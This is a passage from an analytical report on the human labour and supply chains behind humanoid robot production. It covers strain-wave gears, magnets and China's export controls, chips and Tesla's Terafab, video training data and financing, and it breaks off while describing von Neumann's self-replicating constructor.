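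CATL's connector job is the hardest result to reconcile with Brooks's timetable. It requires some dexterity and force control, and CATL announced it only three months after the essay. CATL hasn't published what the robots cost, so we don't know whether the job is profitable, and handling one kind of plug doesn't show general dexterity. Even so, ten years now looks too long for a first narrow use, though Brooks seems to be right about what fine assembly requires.

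The dispute may matter less for robot plants than either side suggests, because a factory can change the task to suit the machine. Engineers can widen the mouth of a hole so parts slide in, choose connectors that give an electrical signal when they lock, and use a screwdriver that measures torque. A robot doesn't need 17,000 receptors to detect that such a screwdriver has stopped at the wrong angle. But these changes would also let an ordinary arm do the job, so humanoids are often least needed for the operations they could take over first.

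### How long hands last

A robot hand used for assembly must be durable as well as capable. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lived enough for industrial use, and that most robots still use two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Tesla's trouble with fragile hands on the Optimus line suggests that this had not changed much by the summer of 2026.

The forearm was also the part of the Figure 02 that failed most often at BMW, because it packs three joints, their electronics and their heat into a small space. Cables running through it bent every time the wrist moved. In the Figure 03, Figure removed these cables and a circuit board and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. That should help, but Figure gave no number for hardware failures, describing it only as "minimal".

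Even a perfect record at BMW would have been little evidence that a humanoid could do assembly work for years. A hand that grips something every ten seconds for 20 hours a day closes 7,200 times a day, or about 2.2 million times in a year of 300 working days. If the Figure 02 gripped each of its 90,000 sheet-metal parts once, that equals less than two weeks of use at this rate.

Makers can also accept that hands wear out and make them quick to replace. The Walker S3's arms and hands detach quickly, which UBTech says cuts repair time by 76%. If a robot ran for 50 hours between breakdowns, cutting a four-hour repair to just under an hour would raise its availability from 93% to 98%. But the plant would still need a supply of new or repaired hands, which are among the hardest parts of the robot to assemble. If each hand lasted 1,000 hours, a humanoid using both hands for 6,000 hours a year would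 wear out 12 a year, and a line of 50 humanoids would wear out 600.

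## Tracing the parts a plant buys

A robot plant works from a bill of materials, the list of every item that goes into one robot. Outsiders rarely see this list, but they can reconstruct its main entries. They can then find out who makes each part, how, with how much human work, and whether the maker could supply ten times as many. The answers differ so much between parts that one scarce component can matter more than all the others combined.

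Figure buys most of the parts for the modules it assembles at BotQ. It designed almost the whole robot, including the motors and sensors, because it found no established supply chain, so many of the parts it buys fit no other company's robot. A plant can switch to another maker of standard bearings in a few weeks, but to change the supplier of a custom motor it has to pay for new tools and repeat its tests.

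Figure says it has checked hundreds of suppliers against its standards for incoming parts, though it doesn't name them. BotQ had built 9,000 actuators of more than ten types by the spring of 2026, an average of fewer than 900 of each. That is a very small order for a gear or bearing factory, which would probably fill it on general-purpose machines that a skilled worker sets up for each batch. If so, these early parts take more human time than later ones will.

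The calculation that gave 90 hours per robot for RoboFab also gives the labour in a bought part, if the supplier publishes its headcount and output. If an imaginary gear maker has 500 employees who each work 1,800 hours a year, and it ships 300,000 gears a year, each gear takes three hours of labour. A robot with 14 of these gears would contain 42 hours of this supplier's labour, slightly more than the 40 hours assumed earlier for final assembly.

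### How makers produce strain-wave gears

The flexible steel cup is the hardest part of a strain-wave gear to make. The maker hardens a forged steel blank and turns it on a lathe until the wall is a few tenths of a millimetre thick. A hobbing machine, whose rotating cutter looks like a screw with blades, then cuts fine teeth around the rim. Many makers also blast the cup with tiny steel balls, which compresses the surface and helps keep cracks from starting. Other machines cut the teeth inside the rigid ring and grind the oval plug, which carries a thin ball bearing that bends to fit its shape.

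The cup bends twice for every turn of the motor. At 2,000 turns a minute, that makes 240 million bends in 1,000 hours, so a scratch that would be harmless on most machine parts can eventually break the gear. This is one reason much of the remaining human work is inspection. Robots can load the lathes and hobbing machines, but people still set up the machines, replace worn cutters and work out why a batch has drifted out of tolerance. In many factories people also match cups to rings by measured size, assemble and grease the gear, and run it to check for noise and play.

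To double its output, a gear maker needs more precision machines, which can take many months to arrive, and people who know how to hold the tolerances. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems dominated this market for decades. China's Leaderdrive and other newcomers have since learned the process and sell at lower prices, but learning it took them years.

Some joints can use planetary gears instead of these gears. Planetary gears are heavier for the same reduction and have more play, but car and tool makers already produce them in huge numbers. Small gears, such as those in a hand, can be made by metal injection moulding, which Figure lists among its new processes. A machine presses a mixture of metal powder and plastic into a mould, and an oven then removes the plastic and fuses the powder. The part shrinks in the oven, so the method suits small gears better than large precise ones.

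### Fourteen million gears

Tesla held its annual shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. *马斯克重磅表态：特斯拉80%收入将来自机器人* (肖, 2026), a summary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, states that a million Optimus robots would need about 14 million strain-wave gears, roughly six times world output. The figure appears in a list of Elon Musk's statements, so readers could easily attribute it to him. *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！马斯克：全球没对手* (克雷西, 2026) presents the same numbers as facts, also without naming a speaker. But according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), a questioner pointed out that a million humanoids would need many millions of precision gears, so the 14 million figure probably came from a shareholder. Neither Chinese report gives a source for world output.

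Both parts of the claim are plausible. Fourteen gears per robot is half of the 28 body actuators that McKinsey counts in an Optimus, and Tesla's earlier designs used strain-wave gears in about half of those joints and screws in the rest. If a million humanoids would need six times world output, all makers together produce about 2.3 million gears a year. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, and these have been the largest market for strain-wave gears. Small arms use them in most of their six or so joints, while heavy arms use a sturdier type of gear in the big joints. At an average of four per robot, new industrial robots would use about 2.2 million a year. That average is a guess, and gear makers have expanded since 2024, so world output could well be twice as high, but a million humanoids would still need three times that many gears.

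The gears would become scarce long before Tesla reached a million robots a year. The table assumes 14 gears per robot for both companies, although Figure hasn't published how many its robot uses.

| Production rate | Gears needed a year | Share of 2.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| BotQ at its stated capacity of 12,000 a year | 168,000 | 7% |
| Tesla in August 2026, at 300–500 a week | 220,000–360,000 | 9–16% |
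| Tesla at 1,000 a week | 730,000 | 31% |
| Figure at 100,000 a year | 1.4 million | 60% |
| Tesla at a million a year | 14 million | 600% |

To meet its forecast of 100,000 robots, Figure would need suppliers to set aside more than half of the strain-wave gears the world makes today, or to build new factories for it. To supply a million Optimus robots as well as their present customers, gear makers would have to raise output to seven times today's level. That would take more than seven years if output grew 30% a year, or just under three if it doubled every year.

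Musk replied that Tesla is inventing new ways to make the gears. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that he named no suppliers. According to *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), from the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网, he also said in his speech that some of Tesla's gear-cutting methods are more than ten times as efficient as existing ones, and that they must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre.

If cutting takes 40% of the machine time for a gear, making it ten times faster saves only 36% of the total, because turning, hardening, grinding and testing take as long as before. To produce the whole gear ten times faster, Tesla would have to speed up each of these steps too. It may be trying to, and a company that plans to make 14 million nearly identical gears can justify special machines that no maker of 300,000 assorted gears could afford. The best evidence of success would be a count of finished gears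 that have passed a life test.

Meanwhile, Tesla seems to be buying gears. Zafar (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears As Taiwanese Suppliers Gear Up*, relays a report in Taiwan's *United Daily News* that Tesla is working with the Taiwanese company Mirle Automation on gears and complete joint modules. 许, in *特斯拉Optimus 3量产倒计时，供应商已开始备货*, adds that Mirle had begun deliveries and that another Taiwanese company, Asia Optical, will supply the lenses for the robot's cameras. Both accounts depend on one newspaper, and Tesla has not confirmed them.

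Mirle is also setting up a gear and actuator plant in Rayong, Thailand, with Kedali, a Shenzhen company. They are using a site Kedali already has, so production could start quickly. Gears from this plant would count as Thai exports from a Taiwanese supplier, but they would depend partly on a Chinese company. To find out how concentrated its supply is, a robot maker has to check who owns each supplier and where that supplier buys its own parts.

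### Screws and bearings

Joints that push instead of turning, such as many knees and ankles, often use a planetary roller screw. A motor turns the screw's nut or its threaded shaft, and several small threaded rollers between them roll along both threads. Because the load spreads over many lines of contact, the screw can take harder shocks than a common ball screw of the same size. One established maker is Schaeffler, which has tried out Digits in its US plants.

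The shaft, nut and rollers start as steel bar. Machines cut rough threads, a furnace or an induction coil hardens them, and a grinding machine removes the last few hundredths of a millimetre. The inside of the nut is the hardest part to grind because the wheel has to be small and sit on a thin arm that bends under load. The rollers have to match in size to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, or the largest one carries most of the load and wears out first. People set up the grinding machines, reshape their wheels, sort the rollers by size and assemble the screw.

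Suppose a million Optimus robots needed 14 million screws, and each screw took one hour on a grinding machine that runs 6,000 hours a year. Grinding them all in a year would take about 2,300 machines, and Bezold and colleagues found that such machines are already in short supply. If one person could look after four machines, grinding the screws would take three and a half hours of human work per robot. Some makers are replacing grinding with faster methods, such as rolling the threads between hard dies, but these are less accurate so far.

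Ordinary ball bearings are at the other extreme. Specialised machines form the balls from steel wire, grind the rings, then assemble and measure the bearings. The industry makes billions a year with few people on each line. If a robot's 30 actuators had three bearings each, BotQ at its stated capacity would need about 1.1 million a year, a very small addition to a big bearing maker's output.

Robots also use crossed-roller bearings, in which each roller lies at a right angle to the next. A single bearing can then take loads from any direction, which makes the joint shorter and lighter. But factories make these bearings in much smaller batches than ordinary bearings, and at some factories workers still insert the rollers one at a time. An entry for "bearings" on a parts list can therefore mean a part that is easy to get or one that takes several months to arrive.

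### Motors and magnets

A robot's joint motor is usually a flat ring of copper coils with a ring of magnets turning inside it. A press stamps thin steel sheets, which a machine stacks into a slotted core. Another machine winds as much copper wire as possible into the slots, because more copper gives more torque for the same heat. A large car-motor factory does all of this with few people. In a small run of a new design, workers often push the coils into place, tie and solder the ends, and glue the magnets to the rotor by hand. The human work per motor should therefore fall steeply as orders grow, even without new technology.

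Making magnets requires a chemical industry. Magnet makers melt neodymium, iron and boron, cast the alloy into flakes and mill the flakes into a powder finer than flour. A press compacts the powder in a strong magnetic field, which lines up the grains, and a furnace bakes it at over 1,000°C. Machines then slice the blocks, coat them against rust and magnetise them. People mainly run the furnaces, move material between steps and check quality.

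Plain neodymium magnets weaken as they heat up, and a robot's joints get hot because there's little room for cooling. Manufacturers therefore usually add a small amount of dysprosium or terbium to motor magnets. Both elements are much rarer than neodymium, and China is even more dominant in refining them.

If a humanoid contains two kilograms of magnets, a million humanoids a year would use 2,000 tonnes, about 1% of the more than 200,000 tonnes the world produces. The magnet industry could supply that without growing much. The danger with magnets, unlike with gears and screws, is that one country refuses to ship them.

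### China's export controls

On 4 April 2025, during its tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require an export licence for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Magnet exports dropped sharply over the next two months while companies waited for licences, and several carmakers stopped production lines for lack of parts. On Tesla's earnings call that April, Musk said the controls had affected Optimus. China wanted an assurance that Tesla wouldn't use the magnets for military purposes, and Tesla was trying to get a licence.

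In October 2025, China announced much broader rules that covered five more rare earths, certain high-performance battery cells, and some foreign goods containing only traces of Chinese material. After presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended these rules until 10 November 2026. The suspension did not apply to the April licences, but China later made them easier to use by granting some magnet makers general licences for repeated shipments to the same customer.

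For a humanoid maker, the April rules matter most. Chinese robot makers can still buy magnets freely at home, but a company building motors in California may have to explain to a foreign government ministry what its robots are for. A general-purpose robot that can lift boxes could also carry ammunition, so the explanation may get harder as the robots improve.

Makers can reduce the risk in several ways. They can keep a few months of stock, which takes up little space at two kilograms per robot. They can use far less dysprosium by spreading it only along the magnet's grain boundaries, where it is most effective, or leave it out by cooling the motor better. Mines and magnet plants are also expanding outside China, but a new separation plant takes years to build. The easiest option is to buy the whole motor or joint from China, because the April rules generally covered magnets and not the finished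 products that contain them, but the maker then gives up its own motor line.

China's strength in the other parts varies. It makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells, according to the International Energy Agency. Japanese and European makers are still strong in precision gears and screws, although China is gaining on them. A robot maker outside China could probably find non-Chinese suppliers for everything except the magnets, but would pay more for most parts.

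### Battery cells and sensors

Battery cells show how little labour a part can take to make once its industry is large. Machines coat metal foil with active material, dry it, press it, cut it and wind it into a roll with a separator film. They then put the roll in a can, add electrolyte and seal it. The cells are charged slowly for the first time and rest for days or weeks while the maker checks for weak ones. A battery factory employs very roughly 100 people for each gigawatt-hour of cells it makes in a year. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, the 2.3 kilowatt-hours of cells in a Figure 03 would take about 25 minutes of human work.

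Humanoids would not strain the supply of cells either. At 130 cells per pack, BotQ would need about 1.6 million cells a year to build robots at its stated capacity. A line making 200 cells a minute could produce them in less than six days. A million robots with batteries of this size would need 2.3 gigawatt-hours. Tesla installed 13.7 gigawatt-hours of large storage batteries in the third quarter of 2026, according to a second report from the portal, 东方财富网's *FSD入华、与SpaceX合并进展、机器人量产，马斯克在股东大会回应一切* (2026). At that rate, Tesla installs enough battery capacity for the million robots in about two weeks.

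Force sensors come from a much smaller industry that relies more on manual work. A typical wrist or ankle sensor is a block of metal with thin beams that bend very slightly under load. A technician, often working under a microscope, glues to the beams tiny strips of foil whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch. Someone then wires and seals the strips and calibrates the sensor by applying known loads in every direction. If this takes three hours per sensor and a robot has four, they require 12 hours of labor, about 30 times as much as the battery cells.

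Machines could take over most of this. Some makers already use silicon gauges that a machine can place, and an automatic rig can apply the loads. Designers can also leave out some sensors and estimate force from the motor's current, though gear friction makes the estimate poor for light touches. Until recently, demand was too low to pay for such automation, because most of the sensors went to research laboratories and a few thousand robot cells.

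Printing is the easy step in making touch sensors. Machines can print thousands of pressure-sensitive circuits on flexible film, much as they do for keyboards. Someone still has to bond the film to a curved fingertip, cover it with a soft skin that won't peel and check that every point responds correctly. Figure developed its own fingertip sensors, so it can't just order more from an established maker. It has to build up production itself or teach a supplier to do it.

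### What vertical integration changes

Musk's answer to nearly all of these shortages is for Tesla to make the parts itself or, as 东方财富网 reports, to help suppliers master the process. If Tesla makes the parts, it doesn't have to share a supplier's output with rivals or pay the supplier's profit margin, and its engineers can change the gear and the joint around it on the same day.

When a plant starts making its own gears, its purchasing list grows, because it now has to buy steel blanks, thin bearings, cutting tools, grinding wheels, furnaces and measuring machines. Suppose a gear costs $100 to buy, and the plant can make it with $30 of materials and $20 of machines and tools. The plant's purchases fall by half, so its closure rises when measured by value. But it still couldn't make any gears if the supply of steel or cutters stopped.

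Tesla wants to control the machines too. Two Chinese reports of the December meeting differ on its progress. 文汇报's *特斯拉：明年Q4规模化生产人形机器人，上海超级工厂将下线第500万台整车* (2026) reports Musk saying that Tesla makes nearly all of its production equipment itself, while 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that Tesla designs nearly all of it. The second version is more likely, since 东方财富网's fuller account also reports Musk talking about designing "machines that make machines". A company can design a gear-cutting machine and still order its motors, guide rails and controller from others. Musk credited much of this work to a team of automation engineers in Germany and said that Tesla might buy more automation companies.

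Tesla has gone furthest with batteries. It refines lithium, has built a plant for cathode material and makes its own lithium iron phosphate cells, so 肖 calls its battery chain basically self-sufficient. But 文汇报 reports that Tesla will make all the components of its battery packs only in the future, if supply conditions allow. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Tesla planned to buy idle equipment for its Nevada cell plant from CATL, the Chinese company that would otherwise have supplied the cells.

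Making motors in-house doesn't secure Tesla's magnet supply, because the motors still need the same magnets under the same licences. To protect its robots from an export ban, Tesla would have to own a magnet plant, a separation plant and a source of ore outside China.

Integration doesn't eliminate the need for human workers either. Musk told shareholders that he expects Tesla's workforce to grow substantially, even with better AI tools, although he was speaking partly about software engineers.

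## Tracing what lies behind the parts: chips, machines, materials and human expertise

A company that made every gear, motor and hand itself would still have to buy chips, metal, electricity and most of its production machines. It would also depend on engineers, on the people whose movements its robots learn from, and on lenders and customers. Robot makers rarely mention these inputs when they talk about robots building robots. The inputs include all of level 5, as well as chips, which are probably the hardest part of level 4.

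### The chips in a humanoid

Figure's robots run Helix on two low-power graphics chips in the body, according to the research firm Sacra. One plans and the other controls movement in real time, so a robot can keep working without a data connection. Tesla designs the chips for Optimus. The next one, AI5, will have about ten times the computing power of the current chip and is due to enter volume production in the second quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese summary of Tesla's December shareholder meeting.

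Tesla has contracts with Samsung and with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Electrek (2026) reported in August that Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, was already producing the AI5 chip. That was probably premature, because Wang (2026) expected the plant to begin its first trial runs in mid-to-late December and commercial production in 2027.

Most of the chips in a humanoid are much simpler. Each joint motor needs a microcontroller and usually six power transistors, which switch the current through its three sets of coils. Thirty actuators use about 210 of these parts, not counting those in the sensors, cameras and battery. They come from older chip plants, and many cost less than a dollar, but a shortage can still stop a production line. In October 2025 a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments over Nexperia, a maker of basic chips, interrupted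 deliveries, which led Honda to halt a car plant in Mexico.

### Why an automated chip plant needs thousands of people

A chip plant, or fab, builds circuits on silicon wafers, which are discs 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch away or add material, clean it and repeat the cycle. An advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps and about three months. People hardly ever touch the wafers. They travel in sealed boxes on rails under the ceiling, and a small robot at each machine loads them. TSMC has extended this transport system to connect several of its largest fabs and also uses mobile robots.

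TSMC nevertheless employs more than 80,000 people. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* describes a shortage of fab workers that could slow down its new plants. Chipmaking needs so many workers largely because the process is so long. If each of 1,000 steps leaves 99.9% of the chips sound, only 37% survive them all, compared with 90% if each step leaves 99.99% sound. Engineers therefore look constantly for steps that have drifted. Software finds many of these problems first, but technicians still have to take the machines apart to clean them and replace worn parts.

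The fab also depends on suppliers that are just as specialised. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light machines that print the finest patterns. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and a laser from Trumpf, both German companies. ASML's engineers install the machines and help keep them running. The wafers start as silicon crystals, which grow in crucibles of very pure quartz. Much of that quartz comes from one small town in North Carolina, where a hurricane shut the mines in September 2024.

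### Terafab

Tesla and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, plan to make their own chips at a plant called Terafab in Grimes County, Texas. *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) describes a first phase of more than $16.8 billion, with 3,000 jobs for engineers, technicians and plant operators. Processors, memory, packaging and testing would share one site of 100 million square feet. According to *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (Evertiq, 2026), the chips would go into Optimus, Tesla's driverless taxi and SpaceX's data centres in space.

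The first phase's budget can cover only part of that building. TSMC has filed plans for a $22.6 billion project in the next county, including $14 billion for tools and equipment (Downing, 2026, *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). If Terafab spent the same share on tools, it would have about $64 per square foot left for construction, less than a plain warehouse usually costs.

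Terafab's schedule is also much shorter than those of experienced chipmakers. TSMC expects to start production at its Texas site in 2031. Samsung began building in Taylor in 2022 and will need about five years, partly because it lacked customers for a while. Musk said in October that Terafab aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, with "big error bars", according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). By December the target had moved to the end of 2028, little more than two years after the companies named the site.

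Tesla is first building a smaller development fab at its car factory near Austin, where it broke ground in April 2026. It plans to start commissioning the fab's machines in the first half of 2027 and hopes for test chips that June. But Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* says the EUV lithography machine could then sit idle for some time while builders finish the plant. Installing and adjusting one usually takes months, so the first test chips will probably be late or rely on older lithography methods.

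The companies' commitment has also been loose. Electrek notes that SpaceX, in its May stock-market filing, called Terafab a "general framework", with no binding commitments and no obligation for either side to continue. The $16.8 billion in August was firmer, but the companies had spoken of $25 billion in March and left the rest vague.

Musk told investors in July that without Terafab, Tesla "simply won't have enough AI chips" to scale up Optimus, according to AllMind's transcript. The robots alone appear to need too few chips to support that claim. A wafer holds about 140 chips of 400 square millimetres, of which perhaps 100 would work. If each Optimus carried two such chips, building a million robots a year would take 20,000 wafers. TSMC shipped about 13 million wafers of that size in 2024. Ten million robots a year would take less than 2% of that total, although most of those wafers used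 older processes.

Terafab's own target suggests the same. Terafab aims to supply a terawatt of computing power a year, measured by the electricity the chips use. If a robot's computer draws 200 watts, a million robots would need 0.02% of that. Terafab is therefore mainly a plan for data centres. Tesla could still run short of robot chips because AI companies are competing for the same factories and memory. It may have to pay more or order years ahead.

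If Terafab works, Tesla would depend less on TSMC and Samsung but no less on people. At $16.8 billion for 3,000 jobs, it would have $5.6 million of plant per worker, which is about as automated as industry gets. Tesla would still get the machines from outside suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* reports Musk saying that these suppliers had sped up their deliveries, so the schedule relies on ASML's workforce as well as Tesla's.

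### Moulds, machine tools and test rigs

A robot plant's production machines come from hundreds of specialist firms. To make a mould, a toolmaker cuts a steel block on a computer-controlled machine and burns out the sharp corners with electric sparks. A worker then polishes the surfaces, often by hand, coats them with blue dye and closes the mould. The dye rubs off where the halves touch first, and the toolmaker grinds those spots down. The mould usually goes back for changes after a few trial parts, because plastic and metal shrink in ways that simulations predict only roughly.

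Lathes, milling machines and grinders need even more careful fitting. On ordinary models, machines grind the rails that guide the moving parts. On the most accurate ones, skilled workers still scrape the sliding surfaces by hand, removing a few thousandths of a millimetre at a time. A grinding machine copies its own errors into the surfaces it cuts, so a builder who wants a more accurate machine has to correct those errors another way, such as by scraping.

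Engineers can make a precise flat surface without a more precise machine. They have known since the nineteenth century that if they rub three metal plates together in pairs and scrape off the high spots each time, all three become flat. Two plates could end up as a matching bowl and dome, but three can only fit one another in every pairing if none is curved. A self-reproducing industrial base would need methods like this to keep its precision from getting worse with each generation. Research groups have built robots that scrape, so the job doesn't seem to require a person, but craftsmen still do most of it.

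Building test rigs and assembly stations is hard to automate for a different reason. Companies make only one or two of each, so the work is not repeated. An engineer designs the frame, a technician wires the control cabinet, and both spend weeks finding out why the gripper drops every fiftieth part. The machines used for mass production are therefore often among the products made with the least automation. That would change if companies built hundreds of identical robot plants, because they would then make the stations in large numbers too.

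Tesla has gone further than its rivals in making its own machines. According to 凤凰网科技, Musk said that Tesla makes nearly all the production equipment for Optimus, but according to another report, he said only that Tesla designs it. Tesla gained the German automation team that Musk praised when it bought the engineering company Grohmann about a decade ago. However, it bought the giant casting presses for its cars from the Italian firm Idra.

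Even on the most generous reading of Musk's statement, people at Tesla build the machines. Level 5 would require robots to build them, which he didn't claim.

### Mines, metal, electricity and buildings

The start of the supply chain is more automated than most of the middle. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia, and driverless trains take the ore to the coast. Staff supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. People still plan the blasting, change the tyres and repair the crushers. Mines with narrow underground tunnels or small ore bodies, including many that supply minor metals, use far less automation.

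Bloomberg reported in 2017 that a mill owned by the Austrian company Voestalpine needed 14 people to roll 500,000 tonnes of steel wire a year. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, that is about three minutes of work per tonne. The steel reaches the mill as finished bars, so the count leaves out workers at the furnaces and mines that supply it. Hot steel moving along a fixed path is close to ideal for automation. Chemical refineries also run with a few control-room operators on a normal day, but every few years they shut down for maintenance and bring in large crews to open, clean and weld the equipment.

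Running the robots takes little electricity. A Figure 03 uses about 460 watts, judging by its battery capacity and running time. A million of them working 20 hours a day would draw just under 0.4 gigawatts on average, less than half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Tesla aims to be able to make 100 gigawatts of solar panels a year in the United States, from refined silicon to finished panels. If those panels averaged a fifth of their peak output, one year's production could run about 50 million such robots. Mines, furnaces and chip plants would need far more power than the robots.

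A solar farm needs few people to run it, and most of the human work goes into building it. In 2024 the US power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that lifts panels onto their frames, the heaviest repetitive job on the site. Crews still prepare the ground, connect the cables and deal with the grid operator.

Construction is probably the least automated of these industries. One of the most advanced examples is the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, where a handful of controllers working for the builder Kajima have run more than a dozen driverless dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers. A dam suits these machines because it is built in layers of the same material. They are less suited to building a factory, where each pipe, duct and cable goes into a space that another trade has just changed.

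### Design, fault-finding and repair

Musk says producing Optimus in volume is 10 to 100 times harder than designing the prototype, 克雷西 reports. If that is even roughly right, most of the engineering goes into the factory and its suppliers. This includes the work of inspectors, who measure samples from suppliers but may also have to visit one and notice that it changes its cutting tools too rarely.

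AI already does a growing part of the desk work. Current models can write and test production software, draft control programs for machines, and search drawings and test records for the likely cause of a fault. According to Figure's spring report, the company's automatic alert and diagnostic system cuts the time to locate a failure to minutes. Its robots also carry software that lets them continue at reduced performance, or stop safely, after a minor fault. No humanoid maker has published the share of its engineering work that AI does, but desk work is probably the human input that will shrink fastest.

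Figure can send a software correction to every robot at once, but people have to open the robots one by one to fix a cracked bracket. The company has organised recalls and built a field service system for robots at its headquarters, at customers' sites and in homes. The alternative is to remove the broken robot. Musk said on the July call that a 70-kilogram robot that breaks down has no wheels, so "you've got to carry it out like a body".

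Repair work grows with the number of robots in use, whereas assembly work grows with the number built. Suppose 1,000 robots each run ten hours a day and need a two-hour repair every 200 hours. They would need 50 repairs a day, or 100 hours of work, enough for about 13 technicians. A fleet of a million would need about 13,000 technicians each day, even if the factory had stopped making new robots. Better reliability reduces this number proportionally, so robots that run 2,000 hours between repairs would need a tenth as many technicians.

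Robots might take over the easier repairs first. Swapping a quick-release arm is much simpler than finding an intermittent cable fault. But a machine that can take apart and repair any robot, even one that has failed in an unfamiliar way, needs most of the skills of final assembly and some that assembly workers don't need.

### Where the robots' skills come from

Figure pays people to film themselves cooking, cleaning, stocking shelves and doing factory jobs. They upload the videos through its app, Index, and Figure uses them to train Helix. *Introducing Index*, published four months after the app's quiet start, reports that people had uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million, a little under a dollar per video. Koetsier reports that in November the total was 37.5 million videos, with 210,000 people in 112 countries uploading each week.

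Users were then uploading 81 minutes of video every second. That is about 117,000 hours a day, or what 65 people work in a year, and averages just under four hours a week per uploader. Analysts audit samples of the uploads to catch users who try to cheat the automatic filters. Figure still gets data from 51 outside producers, although its own collection now exceeds theirs combined.

Tesla also relies on people to train its robots. On the July call, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that Optimus learns from watching Tesla's factory workers, and that a dedicated team provides a smaller number of high-quality demonstrations. The robots then improve through trial and error in what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy.

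This input differs from a gear or a chip because a skill can be copied. Once a model can plug in a connector, every robot with the same hardware can do it, so the human hours that went into the training data serve the whole fleet. If practice by robots gradually replaces filming, the human share could fall a lot. For now, the largest programme is growing by recruiting more people.

Training also takes many chips. Nscale (2026), a London company that rents out computing power, announced in September that Figure had committed to spend an initial $3.5 billion on its services and intended to go beyond $6 billion. The deal could cover up to 100,000 Nvidia graphics chips, with the first available in Barstow, Texas, from the second half of 2027. At two chips per robot, BotQ's stated capacity of 12,000 robots a year would use only 24,000 much less powerful chips. Figure may therefore depend on chip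 plants more for data centres than for robots, and data centres also need builders, electricians and technicians.

### Customers, lenders and school boards

Figure had just over $2 billion in cash in November, less than its initial commitment to Nscale. Figure will pay over several years, but it probably still has to raise more money or earn much more from its robots. Nvidia has invested in both companies, according to The Next Web's *Nscale is selling Figure $3.5bn of compute and buying a stake*. Some of Figure's money therefore comes from firms that profit when Figure spends it, so the deal is weaker evidence of demand for robots than a deal this large would normally be.

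Tesla can draw on its car business, but it too depends on lenders. In July it expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026 and was arranging to borrow up to $30 billion. It had spent more cash that quarter than it took in. If investors lost patience, the Optimus lines would compete for money with Terafab, solar panels and driverless taxis.

Public officials also influence these projects. The small print on production rates in Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists regulatory considerations alongside equipment uptime and component supply. Terafab needed agreements on tax incentives with local school boards, and Techstrong.it reports that hundreds of residents came to a tense county meeting about it. Texas also gave the project a $30 million grant from a job-creation fund, or $10,000 per planned job, and a plant without workers would have trouble qualifying for such a grant.

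Safety concerns can also stop a robot plant. According to Modern Robotics, Figure's former head of product safety sued the company in November 2025, claiming it dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, and no court has ruled on the claims. Whatever the outcome of the suit, judges, insurers and customers' safety officers will decide where humanoids may work near people.

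Technical advances alone do not remove these decisions. An industry that could run without workers might still close because nobody bought its products or a government withdrew a permit.

The table lists each input, what people contribute to it, and whether anyone has paid for a plan to do without them.

| Input | What people do | Funded plan to remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Improve the process, repair machines, build and install chipmaking tools | No. Terafab would move the work in-house and create about 3,000 jobs |
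| Moulds, machine tools, test rigs | Design, fit, wire and adjust them | Partial. Tesla makes or designs most of its equipment, but with human engineers |
| Mining and refining | Plan, blast, maintain, supervise | Partial. Driverless haulage is in daily use, but repairs remain manual |
| Electricity | Build and connect plants, maintain them | Partial. Robots place solar panels |
| Buildings | Most trades | Partial. Driverless machines move earth on some sites |
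| Product and line design, fault-finding | Design, test, inspect suppliers, make decisions | Yes for much of the desk work, through general spending on AI. No for supplier visits and physical tests |
| Repair and field service | Diagnose, open and rebuild robots | No public plan. Quick-release parts reduce the hours |
| Training data | Film and demonstrate tasks, audit videos | Partial. Tesla plans for robots to learn from practice, while Figure is recruiting more people |
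| Computing power for training | Build and maintain data centres | No public plan from Figure or Nscale |
| Finance, customers, permits | Decide whether a plant opens and keeps running | No |

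## Calculating how much human labour is left in a robot

A list of inputs shows where people still work in the production chain, but not how many hours of their work go into each robot. Since the 1940s, theorists have studied what a machine needs to copy itself, and economists have a method for adding up labour across industries that buy from one another. Using both, one can estimate how much human work would remain if robots took over final assembly, or much more of the production chain.

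### Von Neumann's constructor

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only produce things simpler than themselves. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as they are, and over many generations more complicated ones. Von Neumann wanted to show that a machine could do the same.

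His imaginary machine floats in a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts. There are about a dozen kinds, such as girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that join or cut. The machine has three units and a description of what to build. The constructor, A, can build any machine from its description. The copier, B, duplicates descriptions, and the controller, C, switches the other two on and off. To make a copy of the whole machine:

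1. C starts B, which makes two more copies of the description.
2. C starts A, which builds a new A, B and C from one copy and uses up that copy as it works.
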